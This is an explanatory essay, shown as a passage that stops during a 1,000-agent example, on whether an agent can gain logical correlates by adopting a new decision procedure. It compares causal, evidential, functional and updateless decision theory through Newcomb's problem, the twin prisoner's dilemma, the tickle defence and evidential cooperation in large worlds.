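# Can an agent change its logical correlates by adopting a new decision procedure?

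## What is a logical correlate, and what does it mean to adopt a decision procedure?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should take the act with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. They disagree about cases in which the agent's choice is correlated with something that the choice does not influence. In the standard example, an exact copy of the agent faces the same decision in another room. The copy will almost certainly do what the agent does, though neither can affect the other. Some philosophers think the agent should ignore this correlation, and others think it should choose as if it were deciding for both.

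A *logical correlate* of an agent is another agent, a copy or a prediction whose choice correlates with the agent's own because the same or a similar computation produces both. An agent that takes its logical correlates into account has a reason to want more of them, and it might hope to get them by changing how it decides. A *decision procedure* is the process that produces an agent's choices, whatever theory the agent says it accepts. An agent *adopts* a new decision procedure when that procedure replaces its old one, through reflection, self-modification or training. Whether this can give the agent new logical correlates depends on what produces the correlation, which is easiest to see in two old puzzles.

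### The two standard problems

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players, A and B, choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose that cooperating means paying 1 to give the other player 2, and defecting means keeping the money.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1 each | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A defects** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | 0 each |

A gets 1 more by defecting, whatever B does. But they each get 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, B is a copy of A, and both know it.

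In Newcomb's problem, a predictor examines a player and then prepares two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if she predicted that the player would take only that box, or nothing if she predicted that the player would take both. After she leaves, the player takes either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), she has been right 99% of the time.

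David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other prisoner does not take his thousand. The other prisoner serves as the predictor. Lewis connects the two cases through simulation. One way to predict what a person will do is to build a replica of that person, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does. Another human being in the same predicament is also a replica, though a poor one.

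### Four decision theories

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. A CDT agent in the dilemma assigns some probability p to B cooperating and, since it cannot influence B, uses the same p for both of its options. Cooperating is worth 2p − 1 and defecting is worth 2p, so the agent defects, even against its copy. In Newcomb's problem, p is the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both boxes. A good predictor foresees this, so CDT agents usually get $1,000.

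*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. When an EDT agent faces its copy, cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates (worth 1) and defecting is evidence that the copy defects (worth 0), so the agent cooperates. With a 99% reliable predictor, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

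EDT and CDT interpret "if" differently. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates this with the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, then somebody else did" is an update on a piece of news, and hardly anyone would dispute it. "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a claim about how history would have run from a changed starting point, and it is probably false. EDT agents evaluate their acts with the first kind of "if", and CDT agents with the second.

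Yudkowsky and Soares proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function. An FDT agent facing its copy reasons that the same reasoning is running in both rooms. If that reasoning ends in cooperation, both players get 1, and if it ends in defection, both get 0, so the agent cooperates. It also one-boxes, because an accurate predictor has in effect already computed the agent's decision function.

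FDT and EDT agents act alike on these two problems but differ on a third, the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion computes nothing, so the lesion would be the same whatever the agent's decision function output. The lesion and the agent lack what Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*, the relation between two physical systems that compute the same function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly will too. Both might also be pink, but only by coincidence, so if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

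This dependence is also what makes a correlate *logical*, but nobody has a general method for finding it. An FDT agent needs a map of which facts depend on its decision function, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that constructing this map is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* discusses the same problem, including what a map of logical causes would mean. The map is obvious for exact copies, but there is no agreed test of whether two people who have merely read the same books are logical correlates.

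*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the rule of following the policy that looked best from one's prior, before any observations. Wei Dai (2009) introduced it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* by asking the reader to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code S. Choosing what S returns on a given input determines what happens in every program that calls S or a logically equivalent routine. These programs include copies of the agent and good enough predictors, so a UDT agent cooperates and one-boxes. In the formal version by McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. It picks the best mapping, and only then looks up that mapping's output for the input it has received.

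The order of those steps matters when an observation arrives before the choice. In one of Dai's examples, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 before the toss, and a UDT agent pays even after seeing heads, whereas an EDT agent keeps its $100. An FDT agent also pays, at least in the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which also selects policies. Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Neither standard problem gives the player a revealing observation before the choice, so the difference between FDT and UDT rarely matters in what follows.

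None of this has settled which theory is right. Lewis held that a prisoner should take the thousand however alike the two prisoners are. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) defends CDT in every case. He thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. A player then couldn't tell whether they were the real participant or the simulation, and CDT itself would favour taking one box, since the simulated choice causes the real box to be full. This argument does not obviously carry over to the twin prisoner's dilemma, where each copy is a real player and may want money only for itself. Neal thinks a player should defect there.

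### How strong the correlation has to be

Exact copies are a limiting case. For everything short of that it helps to have a number, and Lukas Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, uses a convenient one. Let d be the probability that B cooperates given that A cooperates, minus the probability that B cooperates given that A defects:

d = P(B cooperates | A cooperates) − P(B cooperates | A defects)

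For exact copies d is 1. For players whose choices have nothing to do with each other it is 0.

In the game above, A loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if B cooperates. For an EDT agent, the expected value of cooperating is therefore 2 × P(B cooperates | A cooperates) − 1, and the expected value of defecting is 2 × P(B cooperates | A defects). The first minus the second is 2d − 1, which is positive exactly when d is above 1/2.

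This condition is fairly demanding. Suppose A thinks B will cooperate with probability 0.7 if A does, and 0.3 if A does not. Then d is 0.4, cooperating is worth 0.4, and defecting is worth 0.6, so an EDT agent defects even though it thinks B will probably make the same choice.

The threshold is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player, so it depends on the stakes. In Newcomb's problem the ratio is 1,000 to 1,000,000, so an EDT agent one-boxes whenever d exceeds 0.001. With the 99% predictor, d is 0.98. Lewis's equivalent result is that the theories conflict once the average reliability of the prediction exceeds 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss.

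Some current language models do this arithmetic unaided. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes sample answers from models playing a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the game above with 1 added to every payoff. At a stated similarity of 50%, Kimi K2.6 calculated that both acts had the same expected payoff. It then cooperated in one answer and defected in another because defection was safer. At a similarity of 100%, GPT-5.4-mini noted that both players reason the same way and concluded that both would defect, since defecting dominates. Its answer is an example of an agent recognizing a strong correlation but not using it. These individual answers don't show how often the models reason this way.

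Because d describes A's beliefs, it can change when A learns something about B, even if neither agent otherwise changes. It can also differ between the two agents. If A has already seen what B did, A's choice gives A little evidence about B's, but B may reasonably treat its own choice as strong evidence about A's. Also, d measures correlation of every kind. A similar measure would be high for smoking and the lesion, so a large d is not enough to make B a logical correlate of A.

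### Similarity and prediction

Finnveden distinguishes two ways in which players who cannot communicate may still cooperate. Player A may think that B resembles A, so the considerations that move A will probably move B. Or A may think that B is predicting A's choice and will cooperate if B predicts that A will. To study similarity alone, Finnveden rules out prediction by assuming that nothing B observes, apart from B's own choice and its effects, carries any information about what A does.

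The distinction is less clear when the predictor simulates the participant, because her model is then similar to the participant. It is much clearer with the kind of predictor that Neal considers feasible today, who relies on statistical patterns and might look at a participant's age, school grades or place of birth. Her guesses could easily be accurate enough to push d above 0.001, but they would hardly be logical correlates of the participant's choice, since nothing in a table of ages and grades resembles the participant's deliberation.

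The two routes differ for an agent thinking of changing its procedure. A predictor who examines the agent after the change examines the new procedure, so the change can cause her to predict something else. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would therefore gladly bind itself to one-boxing, provided the commitment took effect before the prediction. A similar agent in a sealed room can't observe A's change of procedure, so if the change correlates with anything that agent does, it must be for some reason other than the change causing it.

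### Three meanings of "adopting a theory"

Saying that someone has "adopted" EDT or FDT could mean any of three things. They may have accepted the theory as true, they may have chosen as it prescribes on some occasion, or they may have been rebuilt so that its rule is now the process that generates their choices.

Accepting a decision theory, acting on it, and rebuilding oneself to run it can easily occur separately. A philosopher can be convinced by the arguments for EDT and still take both boxes when real money is at stake. A committed defender of CDT may want to become another kind of agent, since causal reasoning can favour building a successor that does not reason causally. Acting on a theory is the least clear of the three. Suppose a reader finishes an essay on FDT and cooperates in the next prisoner's dilemma. The process behind that choice might be FDT. It might just as easily be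 a habit of following whatever persuasive thing the reader saw last, in which case the reader's correlates are other suggestible people, many of whom have read a different essay and may choose differently. Only rebuilding is adoption in the strict sense, because only rebuilding replaces one decision procedure with another.

An FDT agent asks what would happen if its present decision process reached a different conclusion. This is easily confused with asking what would happen if it used a different process, but Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly distinguish the two. A comment on the LessWrong post *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* makes the same point: an agent reasoning this way keeps its source code and decision rule, and only determines what they output.

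Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent imagines switching: it goes through a list of alternative decision functions, asks how well it would do with each, and imitates the best. They found that this gains nothing. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually runs, which is the one searching the list and is not on the list itself. To get the right answer, the agent has to imagine the predictor responding as though the agent's actual function behaved like the alternative, which an ordinary FDT agent does anyway. So FDT is a way of taking account of the correlates an agent already has, and it does not follow that an agent acquires any by adopting it.

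### Three questions in one

Whether an agent can change its logical correlates by adopting a new decision procedure is really three questions, and the answers may differ.

Adopting a new decision procedure can lower d for the agent's later choices. Take two identical CDT agents, who defect against each other and get 0, and suppose that an engineer rebuilds only A to run EDT. B still defects whatever A does. If A knows this, d is now about 0 and A defects too. If A wrongly believes that B is still its twin, A cooperates and gets −1. Adoption may instead raise d if A switches from CDT to EDT and B is a stranger who has always run EDT, because their reasoning now has more in common. The size of the increase depends on how much of the correlation comes from the decision theory and how much from shared causes that the switch doesn't change, such as upbringing or training data.

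Adopting a new procedure may itself be evidence about what others adopt. The possible correlation is then between the agents' decisions to switch, which come before any move in the game. The same arithmetic applies. Suppose the old procedure defects and the new one cooperates. Let q be the probability that B switches given that A does, and q₀ the probability that B switches given that A does not. For an EDT agent, switching is worth 2q − 1 and staying is worth 2q₀, so switching is better only if q − q₀ is above 1/2. If B would switch regardless of what A does, A has no reason of this kind to switch, even if A is nearly certain that B will.

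Adopting a decision procedure can change how an agent responds to d without changing d itself. If the same argument instead reaches both of the earlier CDT twins at the same moment and turns them into EDT agents, they cooperate and get 1 each instead of 0. An observer who knew they were copies would put d at 1 both before the argument arrived, when they were reliably defecting together, and afterwards. Each twin is better off for having switched, but its only correlate is the one it started with.

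## Does correlation come from the theory an agent holds or from a shared cause?

The CDT twins in the last example were correlates because someone had copied one from the other, and nothing either twin did later could bring that copying about. This suggests a general objection to the idea that an agent can gain correlates by changing its theory:

1. Two agents who cannot observe each other choose alike only because some earlier fact, such as common source code or a common upbringing, shaped both choices.
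2. An agent that adopts a new theory now does not alter those earlier facts.
3. So adopting a theory gives an agent no new correlates among agents who cannot observe the adoption.

The restriction to agents who cannot observe the adoption sets aside predictors who examine the agent afterwards.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises, though the second is hard to dispute. When the engineer rebuilt only one of two identical twins, their common origin didn't change, but d (the measure of how much one agent's choice tells it about the other's) still fell from 1 to 0. An earlier fact affects a choice only through the process that produces the choice, and adoption replaces that process. So adoption might also make an earlier fact matter when it previously made no difference. Suppose A and B read the same book on ethics at school, and B has always acted on it while A never has.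 If A starts acting on it now, the two will agree more often because they both read that book years ago.

The objector can accept this example and keep a weaker claim, that an agent can gain correlates only among those with whom it already shares some relevant history. That would still be a serious limit, and the claim depends on the first premise.

### Common causes and screening off

The first premise applies a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach put into formal terms in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives his version. Suppose two simultaneous events occur together more often than they would by chance, so that the probability of both is greater than the product of their separate probabilities. Then there is an earlier event C that makes each of them more likely and that satisfies

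P(both | C) = P(first | C) × P(second | C)

and the same equation with "not C" in place of C. In Reichenbach's phrase, C *screens off* the correlation. To someone who knows whether C happened, one event is no longer evidence about the other.

Suppose two brothers, A and B, grew up in the same household. With probability 1/2 the household taught sharing, in which case each brother independently cooperates with probability 0.9. Otherwise each independently cooperates with probability 0.1. Someone who doesn't know whether the household taught sharing should think that B cooperates with probability 0.82 if A does and 0.18 if A doesn't, so the difference, d, is 0.64. Someone who does know should put B's probability of cooperating at 0.9 if it did and 0.1 if it didn't, whatever A does, so d is 0.

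In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, where a player pays 1 to give the other 2, an EDT agent cooperates if d is above 1/2. A brother who runs EDT therefore cooperates if he has forgotten his childhood and defects if he remembers it, even if he remembers being taught to share. The shared cause is the same in both cases, and only his knowledge of it differs.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells used this point in the early 1980s to defend EDT against the smoking lesion problem. The lesion presumably makes a rational person smoke by making them want to. A person who notices that desire already has all the evidence about the lesion that smoking could provide, so they may as well smoke.

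The tickle defence is named after an imagined bodily tickle that reveals the hidden state. Real agents seldom get such a signal, so Eells relied on the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which he called a *metatickle*. He assumed that a common cause can influence a rational choice only through those beliefs and desires.

If that is right, it applies beyond smoking. In Newcomb's problem, whatever the predictor saw in the player must also affect the choice through the player's beliefs and desires, so a player who already knows those beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the opaque box by choosing. Such a player takes both boxes, and by the same reasoning defects against a copy. Eells welcomed this result because it brought EDT into line with CDT. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to benefit from correlates by adopting EDT, since an EDT agent with good enough self-knowledge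 would not benefit even from being correlated with an exact copy.

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) examines whether deliberation really leads to that much self-knowledge. It begins with Brian Skyrms's argument that deliberation often does not. Skyrms's agent starts out undecided and shifts towards whichever option currently looks better. As it grows surer of what it will do, it learns about its own inclinations, and d shrinks. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing looks better as long as d is above 0.001, so the agent drifts towards one-boxing until d falls to 0.001. The options are then equally good and the agent stops, almost sure of taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". An agent that was nearly certain of two-boxing from the start ends up two-boxing, so the result of deliberation depends on the agent's initial inclinations.

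Eells answered by giving the agent an urge to make up its mind. Huttegger thinks this amounts to a new decision theory, because the urge is not among the agent's preferences about outcomes. He instead lets the agent keep deliberating. At the point where Skyrms's agent stops, its act is still evidence about the box, so the agent still has something to learn about itself. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other for as long as they differ, even when the options are equally good. Once the difference between them, d, drops below 0.001, two-boxing becomes the better option. Some of his agents lean towards one-boxing at first, but all of them end up two-boxing. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the preference would switch much sooner, at d = 1/2.

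The model assumes that deliberation keeps producing information, and Huttegger grants that it may not. An agent can keep repeating the same thoughts. Or it may believe that the predictor knows something about its way of deciding that the agent itself can't discover by introspection, in which case the correlation survives. Huttegger says that an agent acts with *integrity* if its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule that it regards as correct. Screening off fails when the agent doubts that it acts with integrity.

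David Lewis replied to Eells that a decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who can't tell how strong their desires are before they act. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of theories, as followed by agents capable of following them. That is reasonable for comparing EDT with CDT, but the agents who might want more correlates are mostly the partly rational ones Lewis described.

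Adopting a decision procedure in the strict sense would bring about something close to integrity, since the rule the agent accepts would then be the process that produces its choices. So switching to EDT may have nearly the opposite effect from the one someone would hope for. An agent that adopts EDT completely and knows its own mind may lose a useful correlation with its copy, while an agent that adopts it half-heartedly and is still partly opaque to itself may keep that correlation.

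Other philosophers use the shared cause to argue for one-boxing. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) argues that a player's psychological make-up causes both the prediction and the choice, and that a rational choice has to be consistent with that make-up. The paper compares the choice to the follow-through of a golf swing, which happens after the ball has gone, though a golfer who plans to skip it will hit the ball badly. It treats everything from the predictor's interview to the final choice as one process, partly so that the player's self-awareness can't break the link between the shared cause and the choice.

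They allow one exception. If the player falls ill and a friend whom the predictor never examined takes her place, the friend should take both boxes. A player who replaced her decision procedure after the interview would be in much the same position as the friend. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a very different conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with a single unbroken process. But the objection doesn't help someone who wants to gain a correlate by switching procedures. The predictor has already allowed for the switch if the interview revealed that it would happen, and otherwise the switch weakens the link between prediction and choice.

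### Copies that share an unknown probability

For copies that choose partly at random, we can calculate how much of the correlation self-knowledge removes. Two instances of a language model with the same weights and the same prompt are a real example. They may choose differently because the model samples its words, but they have the same probability p of cooperating, and given p, their choices are independent. Reichenbach's common cause C either happened or didn't, whereas p can take any value from 0 to 1. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry extends the principle to common causes with many values, each of which should screen off the correlation.

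Suppose the agent is unsure of p, and let m be its average estimate. The probability that both copies cooperate is the average of p², which equals m² + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of the agent's estimate. Therefore

P(B cooperates | A cooperates) = m + Var(p) / m

P(B cooperates | A defects) = m − Var(p) / (1 − m)

and subtracting the second from the first gives

d = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)).

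If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the denominator is the variance of A's act. So d is the share of that variance that comes from uncertainty about p. The rest comes from chance in A's own sampling, which is independent of B. An EDT agent in this game therefore cooperates only if uncertainty about p explains more than half of the variance of its act.

The table works this out for four beliefs about p, each with an average of 1/2.

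| Belief about p | Var(p) | d | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | cooperates |
| Exactly 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | defects |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely (uniform) | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | defects |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), a U-shaped distribution with most weight near 0 and 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | is indifferent |

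In the uniform case, the agent has no idea how likely it is to cooperate. Surprisingly, it still defects, even though it is certain that it faces a copy of itself. A larger reward for defecting against a cooperator makes cooperation harder to justify. If that reward rises from 2 to 10, with the other payoffs unchanged and m still 1/2, the threshold for d rises from 1/2 to 5/6.

Experience also reduces d. For a Beta(a, b) belief, the formula simplifies to d = 1/(a + b + 1), and each time the agent observes its own choice in the same situation, a + b increases by 1. The uniform distribution is Beta(1, 1), so d starts at 1/3 and falls to 1/13 after ten observations. A single observation brings d below 1/2 for every Beta distribution. Few people could say by introspection how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors, but they could find out by keeping a record. An EDT agent that cooperates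 with its copy because it doesn't know its own habits has a reason not to look at such a record.

If A alone adopts a new procedure, its probability is now separate from B's, and the numerator of the formula becomes the covariance between the two. That covariance depends on whether A would learn something about B's tendencies by learning about its own new ones. If the change reaches both copies, as training on shared weights does, the new p may be unfamiliar to the agent and d may rise, perhaps from almost zero, but the copy is still the agent's only correlate.

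### Agreement without a common history

All of this assumes that matching choices have a shared cause in the past. Arithmetic seems to be a counterexample. If two people who have never heard of each other each build a calculator, one from gears and the other from transistors, both calculators will display 56 for 7 × 8. An objector could point out that both makers learned arithmetic and threw away the prototypes that didn't work. That explains why both machines are calculators, but it hardly explains why they agree on 56 rather than 54. They would also agree on a product that neither maker had checked.

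The forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* discusses a version of this example with one calculator on its way to Mars and another on its way to Venus. (Timeless decision theory was a forerunner of FDT.) Suppose we have observed the complete initial state of both machines but have not worked out the answer to their calculation. Complete knowledge of the physical causes should screen off any correlation between the two displays. Yet if we look at one display, we know what the other will show. The post concludes that the result of the calculation is itself a common factor we have not observed.

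This common factor behaves much like an ordinary common cause. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, the calculators make errors. Two display 17 and one displays 18, so the right answer is probably 17. If each is right nine times out of ten, and 17 and 18 looked equally likely beforehand, the probability of 17 is 90%. Once we know the answer, one machine's error is no evidence about another's, as long as the errors are independent. So the answer screens off the correlation, though it isn't an event and doesn't precede the displays in time.

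A similar distinction, between the inputs to a computation and its output, limits the tickle defence. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, an agent that knows its own utility function already has all the evidence its desire to smoke could give it about the gene that plays the lesion's part. The prediction in Newcomb's problem also depends on what the agent's computation outputs. On this view, Eells's defence works for smoking but fails for copies, because an agent that knows its motives perfectly can still be uncertain what they will lead it to do, and while it is uncertain, its choice is evidence about its copy's.

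If this is correct, the first premise of the objection is false, and adoption can do more than the objector allowed. If we refit a device that displays random digits so that it multiplies, it will give the same answers as every working calculator, including any on other planets whose makers had no contact with ours. No past event has to change for this to happen. A decision theory might work in the same way. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that if FDT recommended two-boxing, every FDT agent in history would two-box. An agent that adopted FDT would reach the same verdicts as all of them, whatever their origins.

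I think this succeeds as a counterexample to the premise, but it gives an EDT agent less than it seems to, because two agents can agree without being correlated in the sense of d. Someone who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 learns nothing about what a stranger's calculator will show by giving that answer. Likewise, A's choice is evidence about B's only until A works out what the theory recommends. After that, if A knows that B follows the theory, A already knows what B will do.

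In principle, an FDT agent does not have this difficulty, because it can ask what would follow from a different output even after working out its actual one.

People also follow decision theories less exactly than calculators multiply. In *Notes on Can You Control the Past*, Nate Soares describes himself as a whole person wrapped around an algorithm, and holds that only the algorithm also runs elsewhere. He illustrates partial overlap with two people using different calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1331 to settle a bet, and the other tests whether 1331 is prime. Their aims differ, but the second task may include the same calculation as the first. Similarly, two agents with different decision theories may share the step that settles a particular choice, and two agents with the same theory may reach that choice through different estimates of the odds. An agent that changes its theory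 replaces some of these steps and keeps others.

### Is there a fact about which algorithm a process runs?

The calculator example assumes that two machines can be running the same computation as a matter of fact. William MacAskill denies this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He describes a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it displays a minus sign wherever ours does not, and none wherever ours does. It might be computing the negative of each answer. Or its makers might use the minus sign for positive numbers, in which case it runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks that no fact about the machines themselves makes one description correct rather than the other. If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor is running a player's algorithm, and FDT gives no definite advice.

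He adds that on most accounts of physical computation, one process counts as running very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's decision function, an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

One commenter on the essay replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple translation turns one's outputs into the other's. If a player outputs "two-box" and a French simulation outputs "deux boîtes", the difference in wording does not matter because the words have corresponding effects in the problem. Abram Demski, who researches such theories, replied that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on computation already needs facts about which computations are running. He also suggested that the relevant dependence could be subjective, as probabilities are for Bayesians, but he still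 called the objection a big challenge. The dispute continues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 forum post that presents the two calculators again.

The objection is much less of a problem for EDT. Anyone who knows how the foreign calculator behaves can read our calculator's answer off its display, whether or not the two "really" run the same algorithm, so d is unaffected. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs also determine how to translate between the players' outputs, since cooperating is whatever act lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. MacAskill's point is strongest when the similarity is only partial and we have to decide which correlates are *logical* ones.

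MacAskill has another example about the difference between a shared cause and a shared computation. Suppose that some physical condition S tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in the opaque box. An FDT agent takes both boxes, as in the lesion case. Now suppose instead that someone inspects S and fills the box if S will make the player a one-boxer. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to one-boxing because the case now includes a predictor. He finds it arbitrary that it should matter so much whether S affects the box directly or through another person.

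A defender can answer that the difference between the two cases shouldn't matter. Someone who merely reads S off the player's body computes nothing like the player's deliberation, so an FDT agent can take both boxes in either case. But as MacAskill notes, small steps connect this person to one who fully simulates the player, and at some step an FDT agent has to switch to taking one box. Critics of his essay replied that sharp changes in the best option are normal. For example, a traveller switches hotels when one becomes a penny cheaper than the other. But the traveller can see the prices, and it seems to me that this makes the cases different, because nobody has yet proposed a way to measure algorithmic similarity.

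### Copies that must choose differently

Even an undisputed copy of an agent need not be a correlate in the simple sense of doing the same thing. Wei Dai came up with such a case as a problem for his first version of UDT. A trustworthy experimenter copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

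In Dai's first version of UDT, an agent considered only its response to the input it had actually received. Copy 1 asks what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then both options are worth $10, and copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and might as well choose A too, so they get nothing. Dai fixed this by having UDT select a policy, which here is a mapping from numbers to choices. Two of the four possible mappings earn $10, "1 chooses A and 2 chooses B" and the reverse. Both copies break the tie in the same way and settle on the first mapping, and each then looks up the choice for its own number.

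The copies had the same origin under both versions, so the difference in results here comes from the decision procedure. But the better result also depends on the copies breaking ties in the same way, which they do because of their shared origin. If only one copy adopts the new version, the result depends on which one. If copy 1 does, it chooses A, copy 2 still chooses A, and they get nothing. If copy 2 does, they happen to get $10.

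Dai called the repair straightforward for agents with the same source code and preferences. For agents that differ in both, he suspected there might be no general way to reach a good and fair outcome by considering logical correlations alone, since this had not been enough even for two copies of the same agent.

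## Is the choice of a theory itself correlated with the choices of others?

Adopting a theory can be a choice, and choices can correlate. The shared-cause objection leaves this out by treating adoption as something that happens to an agent. Suppose twins A and B are working out, in separate rooms, which decision theory to adopt. They go through the same arguments with the same habits of thought, so they will almost certainly reach the same answer. If A adopts a cooperative theory, this doesn't change the twins' common origin, but it gives A strong evidence that B has adopted it too. An EDT agent can treat this as a reason to switch.

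This shows that adoption can be evidence about other agents, but not that adoption creates correlates. The strength of A's evidence is again measured by d, here applied to the earlier choice of a theory. Both twins make that choice with their old procedures, so B was A's correlate before either switched. If A instead faces a stranger who decides independently, A's switch is no evidence that the stranger has switched too, even if the two would resemble each other more afterwards.

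The reply also wouldn't persuade a twin who runs CDT, because A's adoption doesn't cause B's. It could persuade only agents whose old procedure already accounts for correlates, and they could have cooperated in the game without adopting a new procedure.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, illustrates the limits of self-modification with the digits of π. An agent could rewrite itself to output the 100th digit of π, and its output would then match every correct computation of that digit anywhere. But it couldn't then make the digit a 6 by outputting 6, because the new program determines its output. Similarly, the refitted calculator in the previous section agrees with every other calculator but can't affect what they display.

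Oesterheld uses the example to argue against a scheme in which an agent rewrites itself to do the opposite of what others do, hoping to defect while they all cooperate. If the agent doesn't correlate with the others, rewriting itself gives it no evidence about them, and it might as well defect. If it does correlate with them, it should expect them to rewrite themselves too. An agent that hopes to gain correlates by adopting a theory faces much the same difficulty, because its decision to adopt the theory is evidence only about agents it already correlates with.

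### Deciding early

However, adoption can preserve a correlation that the agent would otherwise lose. Oesterheld's example builds on a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each answer C or D without consulting the others. A player who answers C gives every other player $2, and a player who answers D gets $5. Each player therefore gets $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D. For an EDT agent that has the same d with each of the other 19 players, C is better if 38d is more than 5, so d only has to exceed about 0.13. The threshold is low because each C answer pays 19 people.

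Hofstadter thought that rational players would all answer C. He compared the problem to long division, where schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choose the answer, and all get the same result. He called this reasoning *superrationality*. Oesterheld prefers to argue from the similarity of the players' decision processes, and says that even if he received such a letter, he wouldn't expect his answer to determine everyone else's.

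In Oesterheld's variant, a postal worker has learned to predict the answers almost perfectly and tells each player what to expect from the others. A player who hears that 18 of the other 19 will answer D learns almost nothing more about them from their own choice, so they answer D as well. Nearly everyone else hears similar news and does the same, which is why the prediction is accurate. But suppose a player resolves at breakfast, before hearing the prediction, to answer C regardless of it. The resolution is then still evidence about what the others are resolving. In Oesterheld's phrase, "lack of knowledge is evidential power". Adopting the policy early therefore helps, but only with players whose decisions were already correlated with this player's at breakfast.

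### Cooperating with agents nobody will meet

Oesterheld thinks that superrationality rarely matters on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He applies it instead to agents too far away for any contact. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite. If so, it probably contains many other agents, some of whom think about cooperation much as we do. Oesterheld called his proposal multiverse-wide superrationality, and later writers call it *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL).

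Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains in its part of the universe. It can either produce 1 more unit of value by its own standards or produce 100 units by the standards of agents who value art, science and flourishing societies. Far away, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of art and misery, and could relieve much of the misery while losing little of the art. Neither agent can reward or punish the other, or learn what the other does. But if they reason alike, each can treat its own generosity as evidence of the other's, and both do better by their own values if both are generous.

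In the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred distinguish evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) from most discussions of acausal trade, in which one agent helps another on condition that the other helps in return, and the two often try to simulate each other. An agent practising ECL relies only on the correlation between its decisions and those of other agents, so who its correlates are is crucial.

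### An example with 1,000 agents

Suppose there are 1,000 agents, of whom 50, including A, reason about decision theory. Each of the 50 can adopt a cooperative theory, under which an agent gives up 1 to create benefits of 2 for others. The value of d is the same between A's adoption and that of each of the other 49 reasoners. The remaining 950 agents never adopt a theory. The value of adopting depends on who receives the benefits.

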